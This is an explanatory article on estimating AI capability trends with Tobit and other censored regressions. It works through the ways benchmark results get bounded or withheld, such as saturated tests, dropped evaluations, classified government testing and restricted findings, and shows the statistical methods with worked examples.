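# Estimating AI Capability Trends from Withheld Benchmark Results with Tobit and Other Censored Regressions

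## The problem of fitting a trend to incomplete AI results

Censored regression methods fit a trend to data in which some values are known only to lie above or below a limit. The best known is the Tobit model, which dates from 1958 and comes from economics. Economists have since applied such methods to surveys that hide the highest incomes. The public record of AI results has a similar gap. Developers publish many of their test results, but they report some strong ones only as a bound and never publish others. The problem is whether an outsider can still estimate how fast AI is progressing if the highest results are missing.

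### Benchmarks, capability and the frontier

Estimates of AI capability trends are based on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking scheme, which evaluators give to many AI models to compare them. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Guessing on a test with four options per question earns about 25%, so the floor is not always zero.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. No model has been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings, even after excluding every model with three scores or fewer. Most of the missing scores are presumably missing because nobody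 ran the test.

Forecasters care less about any one score than about what lies behind it. Latent capability is the underlying quantity that a score is taken to reflect and that nobody observes directly, much as a chess rating stands behind a player's wins and losses. Ho and colleagues give each model a single capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and link them by

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

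The function σ traces an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a gain of two units raises its score to 88%. If the model starts five units above the difficulty, the same gain raises its score only from 99.3% to 99.9%, a difference of less than one question on a hundred-question test. Ho and colleagues concede that using one number per model is a simplification. Claude models, for instance, did better than their method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one.

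In this literature, the frontier means the best models at the time of their release. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a strict version of this definition, counting a model only if it scored higher than every earlier release. The frontier trend is the change in these models' capability over time. Epoch AI measures it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale built by the method of Ho and colleagues and set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out. The estimate for models without such reasoning was 6 points a year.

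Forecasters fit a straight line partly because its slope gives the rate of progress as one number, which they can compare between periods and project into the future. Epoch AI's line, extended to 1 January 2027, reaches about 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Straight lines have also predicted reasonably well compared with other curves. When Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked them against later releases, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of four measures of capability. A straight line still only describes the past. Ho and colleagues note that a line fitted in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, because reasoning models arrived.

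Missing results are especially awkward here because there are so few data points. The 14-points-a-year line is fitted to 13 models, each included because it was the highest scorer at the time.

### The line and its errors

Suppose five invented models, A to E, come out a year apart and score 38, 50, 68, 62 and 82 on a scale that tracks capability evenly. The trend model is

y = a + bt + e,

where y is the score, t the release date in years, a the level at the start and b the yearly rate of progress. The error term e is everything apart from the date that puts a model above or below the line, such as an unusually large training run or a lucky day on the test.

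The usual way to choose a and b is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Here that line starts at 40 and rises 10 points a year. Its errors are −2, 0, +8, −8 and +2, and their squares add up to 136. A line that starts at 38 and rises 11 points a year looks nearly as good, but its squared errors add up to 146.

Many methods also assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve in which small deviations are common and large ones rare. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. If it were 6 points, about two models in three would score within 6 points of the trend line, and about one in forty would score more than 12 points above it. When every score is available, the least-squares slope is right on average as long as the errors average zero at every date, even if they aren't normally distributed.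 The analyst may need to assume a normal distribution when some scores are missing, because the assumption describes the errors that can't be seen.

Greene (2005) explains in *Censored Data and Truncated Distributions* that losing cases according to the outcome, here the benchmark score, biases the fitted trend, while losing them according to the explanatory variable, here the release date, does not. If every result from before 2023 were missing, the estimated slope would be less precise but not biased, provided the true trend was straight.

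### Four ways to lose the same two scores

The table lists four reasons the scores of C and E, the two highest, could be missing, and shows what an outsider would find in the public record in each case.

| Model | Year | True score | Censored at 65 | Truncated at 65 | Missing for unrelated reasons | Selected on the hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
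| C | 2 | 68 | above 65 | no entry | no score | no score |
| D | 3 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| E | 4 | 82 | above 65 | no entry | no score | no score |

A result is **censored** when the analyst knows it exists but knows only that it lies above (or below) a cut-off, here 65. The analyst lacks the exact figures for C and E but still has both models, their dates and a bound for each. Entering 65 for both models gives a slope of 6.6 points a year and deleting them gives 7.7, both below the true slope of 10. Greene warns that deleting censored cases turns the data into a truncated sample and discards information.

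In a **truncated** sample, cases beyond the cut-off are missing entirely. The analyst may know that nothing above 65 is recorded, but does not know that C and E exist, when they came out, or how many others there were. Heckman (2023), in *Definition of Samples*, distinguishes truncation from censoring by whether the number of hidden cases is known, which it is only with censoring. He adds that infinitely many complete distributions are consistent with the same truncated one.

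The fitted slope of 7.7 is too low because high scores are withheld, and the same bias would appear with other numbers. In year 0 the true line is at 40, so a model's score is withheld only if its error is more than +25. In year 4 the line is at 80, and a score is reported only if it is at least 15 points below the line. Later reported scores therefore come increasingly from models that fell below the trend, which flattens the fitted line. *Sample Selection Bias*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the same effect in a study by Hausman and Wise (1977) of education and income among people who earned less than $15,000. The income limit excluded well-educated high earners, so education appeared to raise income less than it did.

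Truncation also distorts which models count as the frontier. D scored lower than C, so it was not the best model when it was released. With C missing, D beats every earlier model still in the record, and Epoch AI's rule would include it in the frontier.

**Missing for unrelated reasons.** Suppose instead that a disk failure at the evaluator's office destroyed the scores of C and E. The analyst knows both models and both dates but has no bound on either score. Importantly, the analyst also knows that the loss had nothing to do with how well the models did. The remaining scores still give a slope of 7.7, but the error is now due to chance. If the failure had destroyed the scores of B and D instead, the slope would have been 11. Over many such failures, the errors would cancel out.

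Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates two kinds of missing data with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, readings go missing "completely at random". If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone recorded the surface each time, the readings are "missing at random" in the technical sense, because within each type of surface the failures are pure chance. A benchmark record in which older models have more gaps could be of this second kind, since the dates are public. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the general conditions under which an analyst may ignore the cause of the gaps. For methods based on likelihood (how probable the data are under each candidate trend), there are two: the data are missing at random, and the parameters governing the gaps are distinct from those under study.

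Results can also be selected on the hidden value, meaning that the chance of a gap depends on the number that is missing. Van Buuren's scale, for example, can fail more often on heavy objects. For C and E, the developer might weigh the publicity a score would bring against what it would reveal to competitors, and publish when the publicity seems to outweigh the disclosure. In the formal version in Heckman's slides, one variable is visible only when a second variable falls in some range. Here the second variable is the developer's expected net benefit from publishing, which is related to the score but not identical to it.

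The analyst knows that C and E exist and when they came out, but has no bound on their scores because there was no fixed cut-off. The fact that the scores are missing carries some information about them, but the analyst cannot tell how much, or even whether it suggests high or low scores, since a developer might equally withhold a result because it was embarrassingly low. This is informative withholding, which depends on the hidden result in a way that no known cut-off captures. It is a real concern for AI data. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) treats public tables of benchmark results as a case of it, since researchers choose which results to report in their papers.

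The last two columns of the table are identical. The analyst therefore needs information beyond the scores to tell whether results are missing by accident or because of a policy.

### Limits of the test and decisions not to publish

A bound on a score can come from the test or from the people who hold the result. *Censoring, truncation, and sample selection* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, uses grades as an example of a limit in the test. The highest grade is an A, so the top students all receive one although their abilities differ. Greene's example is a sold-out stadium, where ticket sales equal the number of seats no matter how many more people wanted to come. A benchmark is saturated in this way when the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count probably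 overstates how many tests have no harder questions left, because their index depends on how tightly the top five models cluster, and models can cluster well below full marks.

When a test is too easy to measure a model's full capability, no exact figure exists, even for the developer, until someone sets a harder test. When a developer withholds a score, it could release the score later, or an outside evaluator with access to the model could run the test again. Epoch AI relies on outside evaluation. It acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results for their own reports, and it adds its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, which appear whatever the outcome. This helps with selective reporting on models that outsiders can use, but not with saturated tests or models that nobody outside the company can access.

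Outsiders often can't tell whether a score is imprecise because of the test's limits or because the developer withheld the exact figure. If a developer announces that its new model "exceeds 95%" on a benchmark, the test may have too few hard questions to support a more precise claim, or the developer may have a precise score and choose not to publish it. A missing result is even harder to interpret, since the developer may have dropped the test as too easy, run it and withheld the score, or never run it.

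The difference between a test's ceiling and a company's threshold for publishing affects the estimated trend. The ceiling is the same for every model that takes the test, and outsiders can estimate it from the published scores, though only roughly, because faulty questions can put the real maximum somewhat below 100%. The publishing threshold may exist only in an internal policy, differ between companies and change from one release to the next.

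Whether an analyst can recover the slope therefore depends on the scale on which capability rises linearly, and on whether developers withhold results above a cut-off that outsiders know or for other reasons. It also depends on whether the errors are normal, and whether enough exact scores remain to check. If the slope cannot be recovered, the remaining question is how much an analyst can still conclude about the rate of progress.

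## How AI results come to be bounded, dropped or kept secret

Most documented gaps in AI results arise because tests run out of hard tasks. Governments and developers also keep some results secret, but these gaps affect different results and leave an analyst with much less information.

Many of the clearest examples concern one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its developer, Anthropic, announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to partner organizations for cyber defence, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 200 pages on the model's abilities and risks, includes a perfect score, several passed thresholds, a group of dropped tests and some redacted details.

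### Tests with too few hard tasks

The perfect score was on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 35 of them, ten times each, and it solved every puzzle every time. Although nobody withheld the score, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so it counts as censored in a trend estimate.

An analyst can estimate that bound. The S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues approaches 100% without reaching it, so no finite capability corresponds to a perfect score. But a model with a true success rate of 99.15% would have only a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on all 350 attempts. With α = 1, that rate corresponds to a capability 4.8 units above the benchmark's difficulty, which is a reasonable lower bound. This assumes that the attempts are independent, however, and ten attempts at one puzzle are less informative than one attempt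 at each of ten puzzles. Counting each puzzle only once lowers the success rate to 91.8% and the bound to 2.4 units.

The same system card has more useful scores from CyberGym, a bigger test with 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. Both scores are far enough below the ceiling to use without adjustment.

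A test without a maximum score can also run out of hard tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running record of results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR has the model attempt each task in a large suite six times, fits an S-shaped curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. To estimate that length accurately, METR needs tasks long enough that the model usually fails them.

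Such tasks are scarce. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". In March it tested an early version of Mythos Preview and, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and METR does not give precise estimates above 16 hours.

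The bound of "at least 16 hours" applies to METR's estimate. The model's true horizon could be lower, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. An analyst can still treat the result as censored at 16 hours if the trend model describes estimates, including their measurement error. But the result does not prove that the model can handle 16-hour tasks half the time.

The uncertainty is large compared with the pace of progress. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, so the interval would span about 11 months of progress. The interval for Opus 4.6 is even wider. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An analyst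 would find an exact figure for Opus 4.6 and only a bound for Mythos Preview, even though the exact figure is no more precise.

Analysis choices also affect results near the limit. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. A 20% correction would lower a 16-hour estimate to 12.8 hours.

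METR has since introduced harder tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks would take humans far longer than the old ones and that some are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older suite, and an analyst who combines results from both suites needs to record which suite METR used for each model.

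Anthropic dealt with saturation partly by dropping tests. Its earlier system cards reported a suite of automated research tasks designed to rule out a dangerous level of ability in AI research. A model that failed them presumably lacked skills it would need to speed up AI development much. Recent models pass nearly all of the tasks, so the suite can no longer rule out that level of ability. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they "do not discriminate between recent model generations".

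The missing results are censored, although they look withheld because Anthropic presumably has the scores. Readers know roughly which results are missing, when Anthropic obtained them and that nearly all lie above a stated level. Anthropic announced the change, gave the reason and referred readers to the Opus 4.6 card for descriptions of the tasks. It also disclosed that recent models pass the thresholds on all but one evaluation in its internal suites.

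Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that it was considering whether to keep reporting hacking-puzzle benchmarks such as Cybench. Its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 highlights newer tests, including Firefox 147, in which a model must turn browser crashes into working attacks.

### Passed thresholds

Sometimes an evaluator states only which thresholds a model has passed. If the model passed one but not the next, the result is an interval report. Anthropic summarized a test of biological sequence modelling this way, reporting that Mythos Preview's average on each of the test's two parts was above the 75th percentile of human participants but below the best human performer's score.

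The chart for this test leaves out every run that scored below the human median. According to the caption, there was only one such run, by Claude Opus 4.5. That note is enough to make the sample censored rather than truncated, because readers know how many points are missing and on which side. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic could have told how many runs the chart omitted.

For the research tasks it still reports, Anthropic gives exact scores next to the thresholds. The table therefore shows what a report of thresholds alone would have hidden. The hours in the table are Anthropic's estimates of equivalent human work.

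| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Thresholds | With thresholds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimization, best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× | 4× (1 hour), 200× (8 hours), 300× (40 hours) | 200–300×, 4–200×, above 300× |
| Time series forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 (40 hours) | fail, fail, pass |
| Language model training, average speed-up | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | above 4× (4–8 hours) | three passes |
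| Training a four-legged robot, highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 (4 hours) | three passes |
| Novel compiler, pass rate on complex tests | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) | three fails |
| Internal suite 2 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 | three passes |

In four of the six rows, the three models would have tied. On language model training, the tie would have hidden a threefold improvement between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. All three models were so far above the threshold that readers could learn almost nothing from it about the pace of change.

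A model's interval can also depend on the test set-up. Opus 4.6 reached its 190× speed-up, just short of the 8-hour threshold, with a standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427×, which clears the 40-hour threshold and beats Mythos Preview's result on the standard scaffold. A report that Opus 4.6 had passed the 40-hour threshold would have been true, but misleading in a comparison with models tested on the standard scaffold.

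### Scores that look exact but are lower bounds

Some published scores understate what a model can do. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers had severely limited the model's time, and Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound. It says the same about a set of outside cybersecurity tests, in which the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

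Safeguards can have a similar effect, and they matter more for independent testing. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 detects cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits. An outside evaluator who tested only Fable 5 would get a precise score that mostly reflected the older model. Entering that score under Fable 5's release date would make progress in cyber capability look slower than it was.

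This is deliberate but not secret. A reader of the card knows that the safeguard lowered the score, and can treat that score as a minimum or use the Mythos 5 score instead. An analyst who takes scores from a leaderboard without reading the card may not notice anything wrong.

### Government secrecy

US Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, tells the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models (quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Under the order, the agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers.

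A week after the order, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed accounts from several people familiar with the matter that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI, a testing body linked to the Commerce Department, had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as 1 May. Senator Budd's letter asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, as far as possible, publish it.

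Later announcements revealed little about the testing. On 3 August the White House said that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date. The document was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Five days later Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the government had released 132 pages of records after the group Protect Democracy requested them and sued. He called the framework only "very partly" revealed.

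For an outsider, the classified results are a truncated sample, because the public knows that the programme exists but not which models the agencies have tested, how many, or how they scored. Publishing the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the names and test dates of the models above it, would turn the missing scores into bounds without disclosing exact scores.

The reported halt at CAISI might bias a trend estimate less. If it covers every leading model, it removes results by date rather than by score, which is the harmless case in Greene's distinction if the trend is straight. But nobody could then use CAISI's reports to check whether the trend had changed after June. Officials could also introduce bias by making exceptions, such as releasing only the results that showed American models ahead.

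Companies, METR and others can still test public models, so the loss is greatest for cyber capability, which the classified process covers, and for models that only the government and the developer can use.

### Findings that developers restrict

A developer can let an outside evaluator study its systems and still limit what the public sees. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study which, according to Newsroom America, claimed that AI might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) examined the study's chart of Anthropic's in-house capability index. Some models on the chart have labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4" instead of names, and dprkay says METR was not allowed to share most of the relevant data. dprkay guessed that Model 4 belonged to the Mythos family because of its timing and high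 score.

The missing names are a minor problem for fitting a trend, because the chart still shows each model's date and index value. The missing benchmark scores are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders can't recalculate the index or check whether a different choice of tests would have changed the trend. These scores are selected, because outsiders know they exist but don't know of any cut-off that would explain why some data are public and some are not.

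Developers also withhold details that support their explanations of results. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, not to help from AI. It calls this its most direct evidence on the question but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the research details are commercially or scientifically sensitive. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more information, but the public has only the measured gain and cannot check its cause.

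### Unreleased and untested models

A developer may publish a model's scores without releasing the model to the general public. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available, so its scores are part of the public record. Internal models with no card are a greater difficulty because outsiders cannot even count them unless the developer or an evaluator mentions them.

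Limited release also makes a model's date ambiguous. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April. METR tested the model in March and published its estimate on 8 May. The first and last of these dates are more than ten weeks apart. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the frontier, it would advance almost 3 points in that time, so an analyst should choose one definition of the date and apply it to every model.

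Evaluators also skip models that anyone can use. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons, and it warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. METR attributes these gaps to limited capacity. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, along with repairs to broken tasks and checks for cheating, and typically takes at least one or two weeks.

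These gaps would have little to do with the hidden results if capacity were the only reason for them, but METR's rules could also make a model's strength affect whether its result is published. METR tends to prioritise evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI, which may favour stronger models. It also publishes an estimate only once it is confident in the number, which is hardest for the strongest models because their time horizons are longer than most of its tasks. These two tendencies would bias the record in opposite directions. METR's explanation does not show that either one accounts for the three missing models.

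### What an outsider can tell

The table lists what someone without inside access can know in each case. "Date" means the model's release date or the test date, whichever is public.

| Form of report | Example | Known to exist? | Date known? | Bound | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks | Mythos Preview on Cybench | Yes | Yes | Ability at or above the test's ceiling | Test too easy | Censored |
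| End of measuring range | METR's horizon for Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | Estimate of at least 16 hours | Too few long tasks | Censored |
| Thresholds passed | Mythos Preview on biological sequences | Yes | Yes | Between the 75th percentile and the best human | Form of summary | Interval |
| Tests dropped | Research tasks scored from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Above the threshold in nearly all cases | Tests too easy | Censored |
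| Safeguarded model | Fable 5 on cyber tests | Yes | Yes | At least about the level of Opus 4.8 | Misuse prevention | Censored |
| Classified tests | Process under Executive Order 14409 | Only the programme | No | None | National security | Truncated |
| Publication halted | CAISI's reports on leading models | Not individually | No | None | Reportedly national security | Truncated, possibly by date alone |
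| Findings restricted | Scores behind METR's study of Anthropic | Yes | For models on the chart | None on individual tests | Developer's confidentiality | Selected |
| Model unreleased | Internal models without a system card | Usually not | Usually not | None | Developer's decision | Truncated |
| Model skipped | GPT-5.5 in METR's record | Model yes, result no | Yes | None | Limited capacity | Probably unrelated to the score |

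Outsiders have a bound in five of the cases. Three are due to saturation, and in the other two the developer published enough information to set a bound. Outsiders have no bound on the missing scores in any of the cases of secrecy. Censored regression is therefore best suited to gaps that nobody created on purpose, and is much less useful for classified tests and unreleased models.

The cases do not show how common each kind of gap is across the industry. Outsiders can count saturated benchmarks, as Akhtar and colleagues did, but they cannot count classified results or unreleased models they have never heard of. Developers may also omit unflattering scores without saying so, and outsiders would have no way to tell. On the available evidence, an analyst who finds a bound in place of a leading model's score should first suspect that the test was too easy. If there is no score at all, the evidence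 does not suggest which cause to suspect first.

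## How the Tobit model uses a result known only to exceed a limit

James Tobin built his model for household spending on durable goods, such as cars and furniture, where the limit is at the bottom of the scale. Many households buy none of these goods in a given year, and spending cannot fall below zero. A plot of spending against income therefore shows a rising cloud of points and a row of points at zero. Tobin proposed a way to fit a line to such data in "Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables" (*Econometrica*, Volume 26, Issue 1, 1958).

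*Tobit Models* (Amemiya, 1982) derives the model from a household's choices. A household's desired spending, y*, is the sum of a term that rises linearly with income and an error for everything else that affects what the household wants. If y* is above the price of the cheapest durable good, the household spends y*. Otherwise, it spends nothing and the survey records a zero. The same linear relationship therefore underlies both the zeros and the purchases.

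Tobin applied the model to 735 non-farm households, relating the share of income they spent on durable goods to the age of the household head and the ratio of the household's liquid assets to its income. Goldberger coined the name "Tobit" in 1964 because the model resembles probit, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes. Economists rarely used it until the early 1970s, when more household surveys became available and computers could handle the calculations.

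Tobin's reasoning suits a hidden benchmark score even better than it suits his own data. In his data, y* is hypothetical for households that buy nothing, because no household makes a negative purchase, but a developer that announces only "above 65%" may well have the exact score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008) make a similar distinction in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*. They point out that a zero in a survey of alcohol use is a valid value, whereas the top mark on an easy test stands in for some larger true value.

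### What goes wrong without the model

For benchmark scores the limit is at the top, so the model becomes

y* = a + bt + e,

y = min(y*, c).

Here y* is the true score, and a, b and t have the same meanings as in the earlier trend model. The public record contains y, which equals y* when y* is below the cut-off c. Otherwise, outsiders learn only that the score is at least c. The error e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This σ is a number, unrelated to the S-shaped function σ(x) in the formula of Ho and colleagues.

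In a simple case, a = 0, b = 1, σ = 1 and c = 2, so the average true score rises by 1 each year, from 0 in year 0 to 4 in year 4. Luck averages out if developers release the same large number of models each year. The table shows what an analyst would then find after either entering every censored result as 2 or dropping the censored results.

| Year | True average | Share above 2 | Average with censored results entered as 2 | Average with censored results dropped |
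|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 84% | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 1.99 | 1.63 |
| Fitted slope | 1 | | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Both columns come from standard formulas for the normal distribution. Let z = (c − a − bt)/σ, the distance from the trend line up to the cut-off in standard deviations. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then

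average with censored results entered as c = (a + bt)Φ(z) − σφ(z) + c(1 − Φ(z)),

average with censored results dropped = a + bt − σφ(z)/Φ(z).

In year 3 the trend line is one standard deviation above the cut-off, so z = −1, Φ(z) = 0.159 and φ(z) = 0.242. The first formula gives 0.476 − 0.242 + 1.683 = 1.92, and the second gives 3 − 1.53 = 1.47.

That term is the average amount by which the surviving scores fall short of the trend. It grows from 0.06 in year 0 to 2.37 in year 4, which flattens the fitted line. Heckman's two-step method, which Amemiya describes, estimates the shortfall at each point and adds it to the regression as an extra variable.

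The slope of 0.41 comes from weighting each year equally. Pooling all the surviving scores would give 0.56, because few scores survive from the later years and the early years dominate the fit. Both estimates are more than 40% below the true rate of progress.

Dividing the fitted slope by the share of results that are exact is not a reliable correction in general. It works in the example, where half the results are exact and entering the rest as 2 gives a slope of 0.50 instead of the true 1, but only because the trend line crosses the cut-off in the middle year. With a cut-off of 3, the corrected slope is 1.07. Amemiya reports a 1981 proof by Greene that the correction works when the explanatory variable has a normal distribution, but warns against relying on it otherwise, and release dates are seldom normally distributed.

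### The likelihood of a hidden score

Tobit neither invents a value for a censored result nor discards it. For any candidate values of a, b and σ, the analyst asks how probable the public record would be, and chooses the values that make it most probable. This is maximum likelihood. The likelihood for an upper limit is

L(a, b, σ) = ∏ over exact results of (1/σ) φ((y − a − bt)/σ) × ∏ over censored results of [1 − Φ((c − a − bt)/σ)].

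The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", with one factor for each model. For an exact result, the factor is the height of the bell curve at the published score, which is larger the closer the line passes to that score. Dividing by σ keeps the total area under the curve at 1 when the curve widens. For a censored result, the factor is the probability that a model with its release date would score above the cut-off.

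Suppose a model from year 3 has a score known only to be above 2. Under the true line, 84% of that year's models score above 2, so the factor is 0.84. The flatter line, fitted with 2 in place of every censored score, is at 1.78 in year 3. With σ = 1, it implies that 41% of that year's models score above 2, so the factor is 0.41. One such result isn't enough to choose between the lines, but hundreds of them make the flatter line extremely improbable.

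Amemiya splits the likelihood into two parts, which shows why Tobit recovers the slope in a large sample. One part uses only whether each result lies above the cut-off, as a probit model would. In the example, the shares below 2 are 98%, 84%, 50%, 16% and 2%, which correspond to z values of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Since z falls by 1 a year, the trend must rise by one standard deviation a year and cross the cut-off in year 2, when z is 0.

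The shares alone don't determine the standard deviation, σ. A trend that started at −4 and rose 3 points a year, with σ = 3, would produce the same five percentages. The exact scores, which enter the other part of the likelihood, distinguish the two trends. In year 2, the half of the scores below the cut-off of 2 average 1.20, which is 0.80 below it. The lower half of a normal distribution averages 0.80 standard deviations below its centre, so σ must be 1. That makes the slope 1 and the starting level 0. Under the steeper trend, the exact scores in year 2 would have averaged −0.39.

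A real analyst has too few models to read off the percentages like this, so a computer searches for the best a, b and σ using all the results together. Olsen proved in 1978 that the Tobit likelihood has only one peak when written in terms of a/σ, b/σ and 1/σ, so a standard search will not get stuck on a false one. Amemiya proved in 1973 that, if the Tobit model is right, the estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge on the true values as the number of cases grows. Under the same assumption, he proved that their errors approach a normal distribution, which justifies the usual confidence intervals in large samples.

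The EM algorithm, which Amemiya also describes, reaches the same answer by a route that is easier to picture:

1. Start with any line and any value of σ.
2. Replace each censored result with the average score that the line implies for a model above the cut-off.
3. Fit a new line by least squares, and update σ with an allowance for the spread of the hidden scores around those averages.
4. Repeat until the line stops moving.

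Starting from the line with a slope of 0.50, and holding σ at 1 for simplicity, the analyst would replace the censored results in year 3 with 2.72 and those in year 4 with 2.91. The new slope is 0.73. Further rounds move the slope toward 1, where it stays. Under the true line, the replacement value in year 3 is 3.29. Averaging the 84% of results entered at 3.29 with the 16% that are exact scores, which average 1.47, gives 3.00, exactly on the line.

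### Varying cut-offs, intervals and truncated samples

The cut-off can differ between AI models. If the analyst knows each cut-off, they can use it as c in that model's censored factor. This matters for METR's time horizons because its older and newer task suites have different limits. Amemiya notes that the Tobit model generally cannot be estimated when the cut-offs are unknown and vary from case to case.

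A test can also have a floor, such as the score expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test. The factor for a result known only to be below a lower limit l is Φ((l − a − bt)/σ). For a result known to lie between two thresholds, the factor is the probability of landing between them. The table gives all the factors, with examples from year 2 of the running case, when the true average is 2.

| Public record | Factor in the likelihood | Example | Value |
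|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score y | (1/σ) φ((y − a − bt)/σ) | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Above c | 1 − Φ((c − a − bt)/σ) | above 2 | 0.50 |
| Below l | Φ((l − a − bt)/σ) | below 0 | 0.02 |
| Between l and u | Φ((u − a − bt)/σ) − Φ((l − a − bt)/σ) | between 1 and 2 | 0.34 |
| Exact score y, from a sample with nothing above c | (1/σ) φ((y − a − bt)/σ) / Φ((c − a − bt)/σ) | 1.4 | 0.67 |

The *intreg* command in Stata, a standard statistics package, fits one line to any mixture of exact, interval and one-sided results. For Anthropic's kernel optimization task, thresholds alone would have given intervals for two of the Claude models and a lower bound for the third. All three results could enter the same regression, although a trend in speed-ups would probably need a logarithmic scale.

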